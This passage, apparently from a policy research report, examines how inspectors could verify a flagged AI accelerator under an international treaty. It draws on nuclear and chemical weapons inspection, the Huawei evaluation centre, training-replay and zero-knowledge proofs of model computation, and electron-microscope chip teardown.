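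Nuclear verification has the same difficulty obtaining a golden copy, a warhead that all sides accept as genuine. Kowitt and colleagues suggest taking it from a randomly chosen deployed weapon, since a state is unlikely to deploy fakes on the chance that an inspector will pick one. Treaty parties could similarly draw reference chips at random from working data centres in several countries. Comparison with these chips would expose a change to one chip or one shipment, but not a back door that the maker had put in every chip, because the reference chips would have it too.

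The laboratory needs more than one reference chip, because genuine chips vary and age differently. Thummala and colleagues note that an old genuine part can look like a counterfeit. Suppose the laboratory tests the flagged chip alongside 19 genuine ones of similar age. Even if nobody has tampered with the flagged chip, it has a 1 in 20 chance of giving the most unusual reading. Over six independent tests, it has a 26% chance of doing so at least once. The laboratory should therefore decide in advance how large a difference would count as evidence, and repeat any surprising measurement.

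### An instrument that both sides distrust

Even a perfect test can fail politically if either side distrusts the instrument. The inspector has to know that it is accurate, and the host has to know that it leaks nothing. The host could supply an instrument that always displays "genuine", and the inspector could supply one that secretly records everything it measures. The conflict gets worse after the measurement, because the inspector wants to examine the instrument for tampering, while the host does not want a device that may contain its secrets to leave the building.

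Nuclear inspectors developed information barriers for this situation. These are devices or procedures that measure something secret and reveal only an agreed result. Chambers (2020), in *Non Proliferation Nuclear Forensics*, gives the example of an inspector who sees only a yes or no on whether an object contains enough nuclear material of the right grade, without the exact figures.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. The two states wanted to place plutonium from dismantled weapons under IAEA monitoring but had to keep the weapon designs secret from the agency, which wanted enough information for a credible and independent check. Detectors behind the barrier measured neutrons and gamma rays from a closed container. American experts demonstrated a prototype at Los Alamos in 1999. According to VCDNP's *Results and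 Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, new governments in Washington and Moscow declared the project a success and ended it in 2002, but the negotiations needed to put it into practice never took place.

Britain and Norway designed the instrument, an information barrier, together. In a June 2009 exercise, Norway played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a weapon, and Britain played an inspector from a state without nuclear weapons. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reports that they tested two prototypes in the barrier's first field test. Joint design means that both sides understand the plans, but it does not prove that the device used in an inspection matches them.

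Complexity makes that proof difficult. Kowitt and colleagues note that information barriers are likely to contain integrated circuits with millions of components, any of which might hide an undeclared function. A chip laboratory would face the same problem, because it would be using chips it cannot fully inspect to examine other chips. Baker and colleagues similarly say that the verifier of an AI treaty would need uncompromised hardware as well as software.

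Researchers at Princeton have suggested using processors from the 1970s and 1980s to inspect warheads. These have only thousands of transistors, large enough to see under an ordinary microscope, and their makers could not have known they would be used this way decades later. Such a processor could easily compare two 32-byte hashes, but computing them would be much harder. At one kilobyte a second, hashing 64 megabytes of firmware would take about 18 hours, and hashing the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100 would take two and a half years.

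Kowitt and colleagues built their device without digital processors. It contains about 500 ordinary electronic parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or cut open. The device sends a pulse of neutrons through an object and counts those that arrive during two agreed time windows. Different forms of uranium absorb neutrons of different speeds, so inspectors can use the counts to tell highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. The circuit blocks all signals outside the windows, and inspectors see only a number on a row of lights. The raw signal passes through only 15 of the parts, so those need the closest examination. A uranium foil of secret thickness sits in front of the object, so inspectors cannot infer the object's composition from the counts but can still compare two objects.

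The device matched enriched uranium plates with one another and told them apart from depleted ones. A chip laboratory could apply the same principle with a simple circuit that compares the power draw of two chips in a few agreed time windows and reveals only whether they differ by more than a set amount. But Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that their work covers only the processing board. Someone could still tamper with the detector, the power supply or the cables, or substitute a part during shipping.

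### One instrument to use, another to take apart

If neither side trusts the supplier, they can choose at random among identical instruments. For example, if the host supplies ten, the two sides jointly draw one for the measurement, and the inspectors take the other nine away and dismantle them. If the host tampered with one instrument, there is only a 10% chance that it will be used, compared with 50% if there were two instruments. The same method protects the host when the inspectors supply the equipment, except that the host's engineers do the dismantling. The used instrument can stay with the host because the dismantled ones have already provided evidence about tampering.

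Random selection works only if dismantling would reveal the tampering. Suppose an examination has a 50% chance of finding a hidden circuit, and the host has put that circuit in all ten instruments. If the examinations of the nine dismantled instruments were independent, the chance of missing it every time would be 0.2%. But a method that misses the circuit once will probably miss it every time, so the chance may be close to 50%. Random selection is therefore much more useful for simple instruments than for complex ones. It also offers no protection if someone alters the chosen instrument after the draw, so both sides have to watch or seal it until the measurement is over.

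### How chemical weapons laboratories earn trust

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has the best-developed system for neutral testing, though few of its laboratories would count as neutral in the everyday sense. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 states, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran, and many belong to armed forces or defence ministries. The system therefore relies on procedures that make it hard for any laboratory to cheat.

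OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis* describes how inspectors first split a sample into eight portions. The inspected state keeps one, inspectors use two for tests on site, and five are available for laboratories elsewhere. The Chemical Weapons Convention text published by the OPCW requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the site, and it allows the inspected state to examine the inspectors' equipment when it enters the country. If one laboratory reports something false, the other laboratory's result or the state's own portion can expose it.

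The laboratories also work blind. OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) describes an exercise in which inspectors collected a sample in Singapore and flew it to Europe. The organisation's own laboratory then packed three identical-looking vials for each of three laboratories, in Britain, South Africa and the United States: the real sample, a control with a known chemical added, and a blank with no relevant chemical. All three laboratories identified the chemical in the control and found nothing in the blank. They also reported the same chemical in the real sample, though one laboratory concentrated the sample further and found an additional one. A laboratory that wanted to clear an ally by reporting nothing would have risked failing on the control.

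To stay on the OPCW's list of designated laboratories, a laboratory must take at least one proficiency test in most years and score at least two As and a B in its last three. One such test gives laboratories 15 days to identify suspect compounds in six samples, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*. In March 2026, four of the 29 laboratories were under suspension, which bars them from receiving real samples. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* adds that the organisation does not disclose which laboratories handle a particular case, which makes them harder to bribe or threaten.

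When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it added a condition that no sample taken in the United States may leave the country for analysis. A treaty on AI chips might meet the same objection, and would then need a laboratory in each major state that foreign staff could enter. To protect trade secrets, some companies also allow inspectors to run their instruments only in a restricted mode, which can prevent chemists from fully identifying what is in a sample.

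The IAEA takes similar precautions with samples from nuclear sites. It labels them with codes that hide their origin, then sends them to its own laboratories and to a network of laboratories in member states.

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, is a weaker model for investigations. A vendor describes what its product should protect and hires a licensed laboratory to test it, and a national body reviews the result and issues a certificate. The laboratory can lose its licence for poor work, but the vendor pays for the evaluation and decides which claims to submit. The certificate also covers a product design, so it is not evidence of what happened to a particular flagged chip.

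### Ten years inside Huawei's equipment

Britain's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) shows what examiners can learn with years of access. It opened in Banbury in November 2010 to examine equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company, for British telephone networks. Huawei owned the centre and supplied source code and hardware. The staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and from 2014 a board led by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) oversaw their work.

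The centre was very good at finding flaws. It completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to network operators, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe they resulted from Chinese state interference. That judgement covered only the flaws the centre had found, so it could not exclude an undiscovered back door. A deliberate flaw might also look exactly like an accidental one.

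After eight years, the centre still could not confirm that the source code it examined was the code running in British networks. The obstacle was Huawei's build process, the steps that turn source code into a finished program. Engineers found outdated tools, leftovers from earlier builds and software that could produce different results from the same code. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported that by the following year the centre had matched eight product builds, but this was still a special project rather than a routine part of Huawei's work. Britain's four operators were also using five versions of the same 5G base station, so checking one version was not enough.

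Chip firmware would raise the same problem. A laboratory can check a flagged chip's firmware against the approved file in minutes, but it must also know that the approved file came from the source code that experts reviewed. The treaty parties should therefore require a repeatable build before they approve any firmware. Even then, a match between source code and program does not show whether the code is secure, as the board said of Huawei's software.

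The centre's independence was real but fragile. Auditors from Ernst & Young found that its safeguards against interference by Huawei's headquarters worked in 2020. However, Huawei was late delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware the centre requested that year, and a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). The board insisted that the NCSC alone must choose the products, but found that the late deliveries had done no harm. A week's delay could matter much more in a treaty dispute.

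American trade sanctions on Huawei also covered the centre and delayed some of its testing tools. In November 2020 it moved to a new company, also owned by Huawei, to escape the sanctions. Huawei had begun replacing American components with others, and the centre expected to need much more hardware analysis to reach the same confidence. A laboratory for AI chips would need an exemption from export controls from the start. Otherwise, one state could stop its work by blocking a shipment of microscopes or reference chips.

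### A chip cannot be split

Investigators cannot divide an AI chip into usable samples the way a chemist can divide a flask of liquid into eight nearly identical portions. The owner therefore has no portion to keep, and if the first laboratory damages the chip, the second cannot repeat the test. Investigators have three partial substitutes for dividing the sample.

Sibling chips come from the same production batch or the same tray. Several laboratories can each examine one, and a shared flaw in the hardware or firmware should appear in all of them. But if the technician altered only the accelerator with the leaking cooling part, its siblings can serve only as reference chips.

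Duplicate images of the flash memory are closer to a split sample. The contents are data, so every laboratory and the owner can have a perfect copy. Laboratories can also share X-ray images and power readings, but any mistake in the original measurement would then affect all of them, so two teams should make separate recordings with different instruments. Both sides should hash all the files immediately.

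For tests that need the chip itself, two laboratories can examine it in turn, with both sides' seals on the container during the transfer. Suppose each laboratory independently detects real tampering 90% of the time and wrongly reports tampering on 2% of untampered chips. If action under the treaty requires both to report tampering, the false accusation rate falls to 0.04%, but the detection rate also falls, to 81%. The second laboratory's result depends on how carefully the first handled the chip, so any test that might change the chip should wait until both laboratories have finished the harmless ones.

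Blind controls would work well here. A central office could send each laboratory four chips of similar age: the flagged chip, two genuine chips, and one with a small, deliberate alteration. The laboratory would not know which serial number was under suspicion. If it missed the deliberate alteration, its finding that the flagged chip was clean would be weak evidence. Visible marks from the broken seal could identify the flagged chip, so the office would have to photograph them, then either repair them or make the same marks on the other three.

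### Who could do the work

Very few people know enough about advanced chips to run these tests well, and most of them work for companies with an interest in the result. Nvidia designs most of the leading accelerators, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and a few South Korean and American companies supply most of the high-bandwidth memory. Specialist firms, universities and military laboratories can also analyse chips, but they lack the maker's design files and internal test programs.

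Staff would be hard to find. The Huawei centre had 39 people at the end of 2020 and expected trouble hiring more. In earlier years, many applicants had failed to meet its clearance requirements. A treaty laboratory would have even fewer candidates, because its staff would need to be acceptable to several rival governments.

The laboratory would need the maker's help, because only the maker can explain every region of the flash memory or say which electrical readings are normal for a new model. But the maker might want to hide a defect in its product, or its government might put pressure on it. The treaty body could therefore ask the maker to commit to the expected results before it learns which chip is under suspicion. The laboratory's own staff should handle the chip, choose the tests and control the reference chips, while the maker's engineers answer questions in writing. The treaty parties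 should pay for the work jointly, because a laboratory that depends on the maker for its next contract would have a reason to be lenient.

In one workable arrangement, each rival state would nominate a laboratory and a third country would prepare the blind controls. The laboratories would not have to be impartial, because if both passed the controls and reported that the accelerator's firmware and package matched the reference chips, neither government could easily dismiss the result as the other's fabrication.

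## Rerunning a disputed workload without showing the weights

Even if an accelerator matches its reference chips perfectly, its owner may have lied about what it computed. Investigators can test the owner's account by repeating part of the declared work on a machine they trust and comparing the results. The owner must have kept enough records to repeat the work, and must have committed to them before knowing which part the investigators would choose. Nobody has tried this on a flagged chip, but researchers have tested several steps in the method.

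### Replaying a segment of training

Shavit calls the necessary records a training transcript. It contains the code, settings and random seed, the training data in the order of use, and snapshots of the complete weights, taken every *k* steps. A check could work as follows:

1. During training, the owner saves the transcript and sends the inspectors salted hashes of its parts.
2. The inspectors choose a random segment, which starts at snapshot W(i) and ends *k* steps later at W(i+k).
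3. The owner loads the records of that segment onto the trusted machine, which checks them against the hashes.
4. The machine starts from W(i), repeats the *k* steps and arrives at its own final weights, W′(i+k).
5. It accepts the segment if ‖W(i+k) − W′(i+k)‖ < ε, which means that the distance between the two sets of weights is below a small tolerance, ε.

To connect the transcript to a flagged chip, investigators use the hashes that the chip's firmware took at random moments. The owner gives the machine the shard of weights that produced one of these hashes. The machine uses the hash to confirm that the shard is the original, then checks that the replayed weights contain nearly the same numbers in the same place. Comparing hashes alone would not work, because a difference in the last digit of one weight would change the whole hash.

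Suppose the 30-day training run on 1,000 chips described earlier took 100,000 steps. With a snapshot every 10 steps, it has 10,000 segments of about four minutes each, and replaying 150 of them takes 1.5% of the original computation. With a snapshot every 100 steps, 150 replays would take 15%. But saving every 10 steps needs ten times as much storage, about 1.9 petabytes for a model with 93 billion parameters at two bytes per weight. Many training methods also keep two running averages for each weight, and including these in the snapshots at least triples the storage.

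### How many segments to replay

If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and inspectors replay *n* random ones, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If 2% are false, 150 replays have about a 95% chance of finding one. If only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to 14%, and the inspectors would need about 3,000 replays to reach 95%.

An owner may need to falsify only one segment to cheat. For example, they could secretly train the model on forbidden data for a week, insert the resulting weights at one snapshot and continue honestly from there. Only the segment with that jump would be false, and replaying 150 of 10,000 segments at random would find it 1.5% of the time. Shavit suggests that owners may have to disclose the distance between neighbouring snapshots. Inspectors could then replay segments with unusually large jumps as well as random ones. The owner could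 hide the jump by spreading it over many segments, but that would increase *f*.

The formula assumes that a replay always detects a false segment, but whether it does depends on the tolerance. It also assumes that the owner cannot predict which segments will be replayed. Some proof systems choose the segments from a hash of the owner's records instead of drawing them live. An owner could then keep changing an irrelevant detail in the records until the choice missed every false segment. With a 5% chance of escaping each time, this would take about 20 attempts on average.

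*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system for checking commercial AI models' answers that allows for up to 2⁶⁴ such attempts. Even if half of the computation is false, the system needs 315 samples per answer, or 153 with an outside random seed and a weaker guarantee. Inspectors in a treaty dispute could avoid most of this sampling by drawing the segments jointly with the owner after all the hashes have arrived.

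Finally, the records have to cover all the work, because inspectors cannot draw a segment that the owner never recorded.

### Known weaknesses of proof-of-learning

Shavit's scheme builds on *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which was meant to settle disputes over who trained a model. A thief who has only the final weights would have to invent a training history that leads to them. Later papers described invented histories that passed the original checks. As of 2023, Shavit knew of no provably secure method. In 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated the approach as needing research and development.

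A treaty makes the problem harder because the owner knows the true history and can build a false one from it. A state might also spend more on the forgery than the training cost, which a thief would have no reason to do.

An owner could falsely claim that a snapshot shows random starting weights and that no training had taken place. An owner could also report one long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting from fresh random weights. To prevent both, the treaty could require every run to start from weights that a public random-number generator produces from a short seed. Inspectors could then regenerate the starting weights themselves.

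A more sophisticated way to cheat would be to work backwards from a snapshot to a false training history that ends there. This is much harder if the owner has to commit to the data and settings before training starts, because nobody yet knows which weights will result. However, reinforcement learning creates its training data during training, so the owner cannot commit to that data in advance.

Inspectors can also keep some of their tests secret, so the owner would have to commit to a forgery without knowing which tests it must pass. Even so, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be impossible to know whether other transcripts could also lead to the same weights.

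### Why honest replays differ

Chips round the result of almost every calculation, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 twice. Each time, it gets 1,004 and rounds it to 1,000. If it instead adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

Real chips keep more digits, but they add up billions of numbers in an order that depends on the chip model, the software, the number of chips and how many requests the machine is handling at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen3 model was given the same question 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it was set to always choose the most likely next word. In training, each step starts from the slightly different weights left by the previous one, so two honest runs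 gradually drift apart.

An owner can remove this noise by making all calculations run in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) puts the overhead at 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. The overhead is much higher when several chips share the calculations within each layer, because the available settings then cut the speed of communication between chips by 64% to 89%. The machine that repeats the work would also need the same hardware and software as the original.

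Otherwise, inspectors have to set a tolerance, ε. They can have several approved machines repeat the same honest segments, measure the distances between the results and set ε above nearly all of those distances. Shorter segments accumulate less noise and allow a smaller ε, so a cheater can change less without being detected.

The false-alarm rate must be very low. If each honest replay had a 1% chance of failing, 150 replays would produce at least one false alarm 78% of the time. With a 0.01% chance, this falls to 1.5%. Inspectors should repeat any failed segment on a second machine, since a faulty chip could also cause a failure.

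### Checking answers despite the noise

A flagged chip may have been running a model for users instead of training one. Karvonen and colleagues developed a test called Token-DiFR for this case. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software then adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, they add the same noise and should pick the same token.

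The verifier feeds the question and the finished answer into its own copy of the model. It can process all the tokens at once, which is often three to five times as fast as generating them. At each position, it subtracts the total for the provider's token from the highest total. This gap is zero if the verifier's copy and the provider picked the same token, small if rounding changed a close choice, and often larger if the provider used a different model. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens.

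Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They ran each model in nine configurations, some honest and some altered, and collected about a million tokens from each. They scored how well the test separated honest from altered batches at a 1% false-alarm rate, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The test detected weights cut to four bits with a score above 0.999 within 300 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, which was storing the model's working memory of the conversation in eight bits. The verifier needs many tokens because more than 95% often matched its own even after a minor alteration, compared with over 98% when the provider was honest.

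The test performed worse when honest providers used different kinds of GPU. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it could not reliably detect a small increase in randomness unless provider and verifier used matching equipment. One software package that an honest provider might use differed so much from the others that Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the main comparison. Its deviations were about as large as those caused by the eight-bit working memory. A treaty would therefore have to specify, before any dispute, which software honest providers may use.

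A second test, Activation-DiFR, compares short fingerprints of the model's internal values. It detected four-bit weights from two tokens, but the provider has to store up to several bytes per token. The test also cannot show that the model wrote the text, because a provider could compute correct fingerprints for any text. Token-DiFR, by contrast, adds no computation for the provider.

Both tests would require the owner to keep users' questions and answers, and Token-DiFR also requires the seeds. The verifier needs the weights, so a treaty would still need a way to hide them.

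### Hiding the weights

| Method | How the weights could leak | What inspectors have to trust | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed cluster | Someone gets data past the guards or defeats the wipe | The cluster's hardware | Designs |
| Secure enclave | Someone breaks the chip's isolation | The maker's keys, hardware and firmware | Isolation features on sale |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics or the software has a flaw | The same mathematics and software | Inference with 400.7 billion parameters; limited kinds of training |

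### A sealed cluster

Shavit proposes a cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. A neutral party could run it, or both sides could guard it together. It should use the same type of chip as the disputed work. The check has five steps:

1. The inspectors enter the hashes of the chosen segments.
2. The owner loads the weights, data and code.
3. The cluster checks the hashes, replays the segments and compares the results.
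4. It displays only "passed" or "failed".
5. Both sides watch as it is switched off and cleared.

The rerun adds no cryptography to the computation. For the example 30-day run, a cluster of 100 chips would take about 43 minutes per segment, or four and a half days for all 150 segments. Using fewer chips than the original run changes the order of additions, so inspectors have to set the tolerance for that arrangement too.

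A malicious inspection program could leak the weights through its verdicts, for example by reporting "passed" whenever a particular bit of the weights was 1. A limit on the number of yes-or-no answers restricts this leak too, so inspectors can keep their tests secret, as long as the owner is sure that only the verdict leaves the room.

Gaining that confidence is an information-barrier problem, as it is in a neutral laboratory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this difficult with existing chips and suggests on-site staff with little outside contact as an additional safeguard. It rates the method's feasibility as medium and estimates that development would take one to six years.

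### Secure enclaves

Confidential computing, which some AI chips already offer, runs a program in a secure enclave that hardware isolates from the machine's owner. An enclave could replace a sealed cluster and would not need a special building. The inspectors request an attestation of the program the enclave is running, the owner sends the enclave the encrypted weights, and the enclave returns a signed verdict.

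*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that reduces the work done inside the enclave. During training, the owner's ordinary chips divide the model into blocks of layers, record the values passed between blocks and commit to hashes of those values. The client later picks some layers and training steps. The enclave checks the stored values against the hashes, reruns only the selected layers and steps, and compares the results. The enclave takes no part in the original training, so it does not slow that training down.

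Song objects that enclaves shift trust to the chip vendor's keys, firmware and protection against leaks through physical signals. In a treaty dispute, the vendor may be from one of the rival states. The published attacks on attestation also relied on physical access, which the owner has in its data centre, so an enclave there provides poor evidence. An enclave would be more convincing in a guarded room, where it could add a second layer of protection to a sealed cluster.

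### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner can do the computation on its own machines. The inspectors need no trusted chip and can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

1. The owner commits to the weights.
2. It runs the computation and commits to the intermediate values.
3. Random numbers, fixed only after these commitments, combine an enormous number of equations into a few.
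4. The owner shows that the combined equations hold, with random masks hiding the values inside them.
5. The inspectors check the answers against the commitments.

Random numbers make it possible to check a matrix multiplication with much less computation than redoing it. To check that A × B = C, someone can pick a random column of numbers, *r*, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 300 million multiplications, compared with a trillion to multiply A and B in the ordinary way. Proof systems use related methods on values that stay hidden.

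Proofs of inference have improved quickly. In 2024, zkLLM could prove a pass through a model of up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve and suggested that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that FlashProve proves inference for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses 16.15 billion of them per token. One H100 proves about 111 tokens per second, and each proof is about 18.8 megabytes.

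Proving still takes 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as an ordinary system takes to process the same text, according to Song. An hour of ordinary processing would therefore take three to four days to prove on the same number of GPUs. FlashProve's default proof also checks only one new token after each window of text.

Solberg's own system, Sable, covers every token of an answer and the random choices behind it. It proves 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Its proofs generally take 41 to 50 times as long as the inference. But Sable is not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights.

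Both systems also replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because the rounding in ordinary arithmetic is hard to prove. FlashProve's version differs from the 16-bit model in its most likely token at 6.8% to 9.4% of positions, and Sable's does at 13.7%. The proofs therefore cannot confirm what a flagged chip computed in the past unless its owner was already using the whole-number version at the time.

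Sampling can reduce the computation needed for proofs. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applied sampled layer-by-layer proofs to Llama-2-70B in a single run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a full pass of Llama-2-7B in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needs 388 seconds to prove one. However, the faster method relies on weaker assumptions, and its proofs disclose some of the weights. Song's system checks samples of the original arithmetic and hides the weights, but by default it tolerates errors in up to just under half of the computation. Lowering that limit to a tenth would increase the number of samples from 315 to 2,073.

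### Proofs of training

Training is much harder to prove, because every step also calculates changes to the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Kaizen system needs 882 seconds to prove each step for a network with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years, even though the network is thousands of times smaller than a leading model.

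Proving is faster if the owner trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of 17 to 31 seconds per step, depending on how many weights are added. A system called VeriLoRA has scaled to models with 13 billion parameters, where each step takes about 250 seconds to prove.

Liang and colleagues propose proving a finished model's test result instead of its training. The owner commits to the model, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the owner proves the model's result on them. Liang and colleagues estimate that the proof would take 131 seconds for a model of 13 billion parameters, based on measurements of its separate operations. This could help enforce a limit on what models can do, but it would not show how much computation or which data the owner used for training.

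Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose combining proofs with random replay. The owner commits to intermediate values during training, and a device under the auditor's control records hashes of the traffic between machines. When the auditor challenges a step, the owner repeats it and proves that the ordinary arithmetic matches both records. The researchers expect this to slow training by about 2% to 10% and estimate that a working prototype would take about three years. Nobody has built the system, and the design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or sparse models, both common among leading models.

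For a dispute over training, a sealed cluster looks like the most practical choice for now. It can repeat the original arithmetic at full scale, and its main difficulties are political and physical.

### What a match leaves open

A match shows that the declared work is consistent with the record, but does not by itself show which chip did the work. Song makes this point about proofs of inference, which show that a provider has a valid computation but not which GPU performed it. An owner could carry out the declared work later on other machines. Only the hashes that the flagged chip signed at the time connect the work to that chip.

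A match also does not rule out other, unrecorded work on the same chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* treats verifying declared work and ruling out undeclared work as separate goals. Traffic records help with the second, but Baker and colleagues warn that an owner could hide the real model or data in harmless-looking inputs and outputs.

Replay can still put an upper limit on the time spent on hidden work. If the owner declares 24 hours of work and the trusted machine finishes it in 18 on the same type of chip, the owner has to explain the other six hours. Honest jobs also lose time to faults and waiting, so a gap alone is weak evidence of hidden work. Power readings further narrow the possible explanations.

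In the case of the leaking cooling part, suppose the accelerator was part of a training job that paused at 02:04 and resumed after 08:09. Investigators could replay the segment that spans the pause. A match would show that the job continued from where it stopped, as the owner says. But the replay would still match if someone had used the chip for other work during the pause and then reloaded the last snapshot.

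## Taking a chip apart

Anything a flagged chip signs, including the hashes used in a replay, can be trusted only if the chip has the approved circuit. Laboratories can look for alterations by stripping the circuit layer by layer and photographing it under an electron microscope, which destroys the chip.

This method works best when investigators suspect tampering at the factory. A technician with an open enclosure could hardly alter transistors in six hours. Laboratories can cut or add single wires in a finished chip with a focused ion beam, a fine jet of charged atoms. But they need a vacuum chamber and a bare die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuit). In the case of the leaking cooling part, examiners would mainly look for marks of an attack on the keys, such as a drilled hole or a patch of thinned silicon. They could probably see these soon after opening the package, and might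 not need to go further.

### From package to picture

*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers on recovering circuits from chips and analysing them. The laboratory first opens the package. Acid dissolves plastic, the most common packaging material. Advanced packages may hold several dies under a metal lid, which the laboratory has to mill off. At this point, laboratories often destroy one sample by cutting through it to see the material and thickness of each layer. Investigators have only one flagged chip, so they would have to cut a reference chip instead.

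The next step is delayering, in which laboratories remove the chip's layers one at a time with chemicals, polishing or an ion beam. They have to keep the surface flat and stop at exactly the right depth. Uneven polishing can wear away part of a layer before anyone has photographed it.

A scanning electron microscope then sweeps a beam of electrons across the exposed layer and measures the electrons that come off. Operators use one kind of detector to distinguish metal wires from the insulation around them, and another for the fine surface of the transistor gates. Each image covers only a small area, so operators take overlapping images and software stitches them together. The software then lines up each layer with the one below, so examiners can follow connections between layers.

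Investigators can compare the images with the maker's design file or with images of a reference chip. They don't need to reconstruct the netlist, the complete list of logic gates and the connections between them, as a competitor copying the chip would. Electronic Device Failure Analysis, a trade magazine, describes an early method that subtracted one chip's image from the other's without allowing for differences in imaging or manufacturing.

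People still have to check the results. Karadağ and colleagues consider fully automated recognition unrealistic, and software trained on one chip often does badly on another. They also examined the software, images and other materials published with 30 of the papers and could reproduce the key results of only seven. Treaty parties would therefore need to agree, before any dispute, on a method that both sides' laboratories had already repeated successfully.

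### The size of the job

The processor die of an H100 measures 814 square millimetres. If each pixel is 5 nanometres wide, one layer takes about 3.3 × 10¹³ pixels, or 33 terabytes at one byte per pixel. Modern processors have more than 15 layers of wiring, according to *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022). Sixteen layers at this resolution would fill about 520 terabytes, although the upper wires are much coarser and need less detail. These figures exclude the memory stacks in the same package.

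Storage is affordable, but microscope time is a bigger problem. A beam that spent 100 nanoseconds on each pixel would need 38 days per layer, not counting the time to move the chip between tiles. Actual imaging has been slower. In the best-documented experiment, described below, researchers took about 36 hours to image 0.962 square millimetres of one layer. At that speed, one layer of an H100 would take about three and a half years, and a microscope 20 times as fast would need about two months.

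Karadağ and colleagues estimate that preparation and imaging equipment costs millions of dollars. There seems to be no public estimate of the cost of examining a complete accelerator.

### Forty planted changes

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues worked with Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office to test how well examiners could find malicious changes in real chips. The chips came from four manufacturing generations, named 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, where smaller numbers mean smaller transistors.

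Designers build digital circuits mostly from standard cells, which are ready-made groups of transistors that each perform a simple operation. Filler cells occupy the gaps between them. An attacker could put a working cell where the design has a filler, or replace a working cell with one that performs a different operation.

The researchers could not alter finished chips, so one team altered the design files instead. For each chip, the team made ten changes at random positions, which made it look as if the factory had added four cells and replaced six. A second team had to find the differences without knowing where they were.

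The second team worked from the back of each chip. It milled away the package, etched off the silicon and photographed the lowest layer, which shows the cells. The team therefore didn't have to remove all the wiring layers one by one, but it could not have found a change that affected only the upper wiring.

Software then matched the images to the design, cell by cell. To find added cells, it searched for vias, the small vertical metal connections, in places where the design had only filler. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell's image with an image of another cell that was supposed to be the same type.

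| Generation | Cells | Area imaged | Microscope time | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.089 mm² | 34 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.848 mm² | 23 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.052 mm² | 53 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.962 mm² | 36 hours | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

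The team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that a single speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The university expects cleaner rooms and microscopes designed for chips to improve the results.

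All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Six replacements are too few to give a reliable detection rate for that generation. The team that planted the changes also chose them at random, whereas a real attacker would look for cells that are hard to tell apart.

### Cells that look the same

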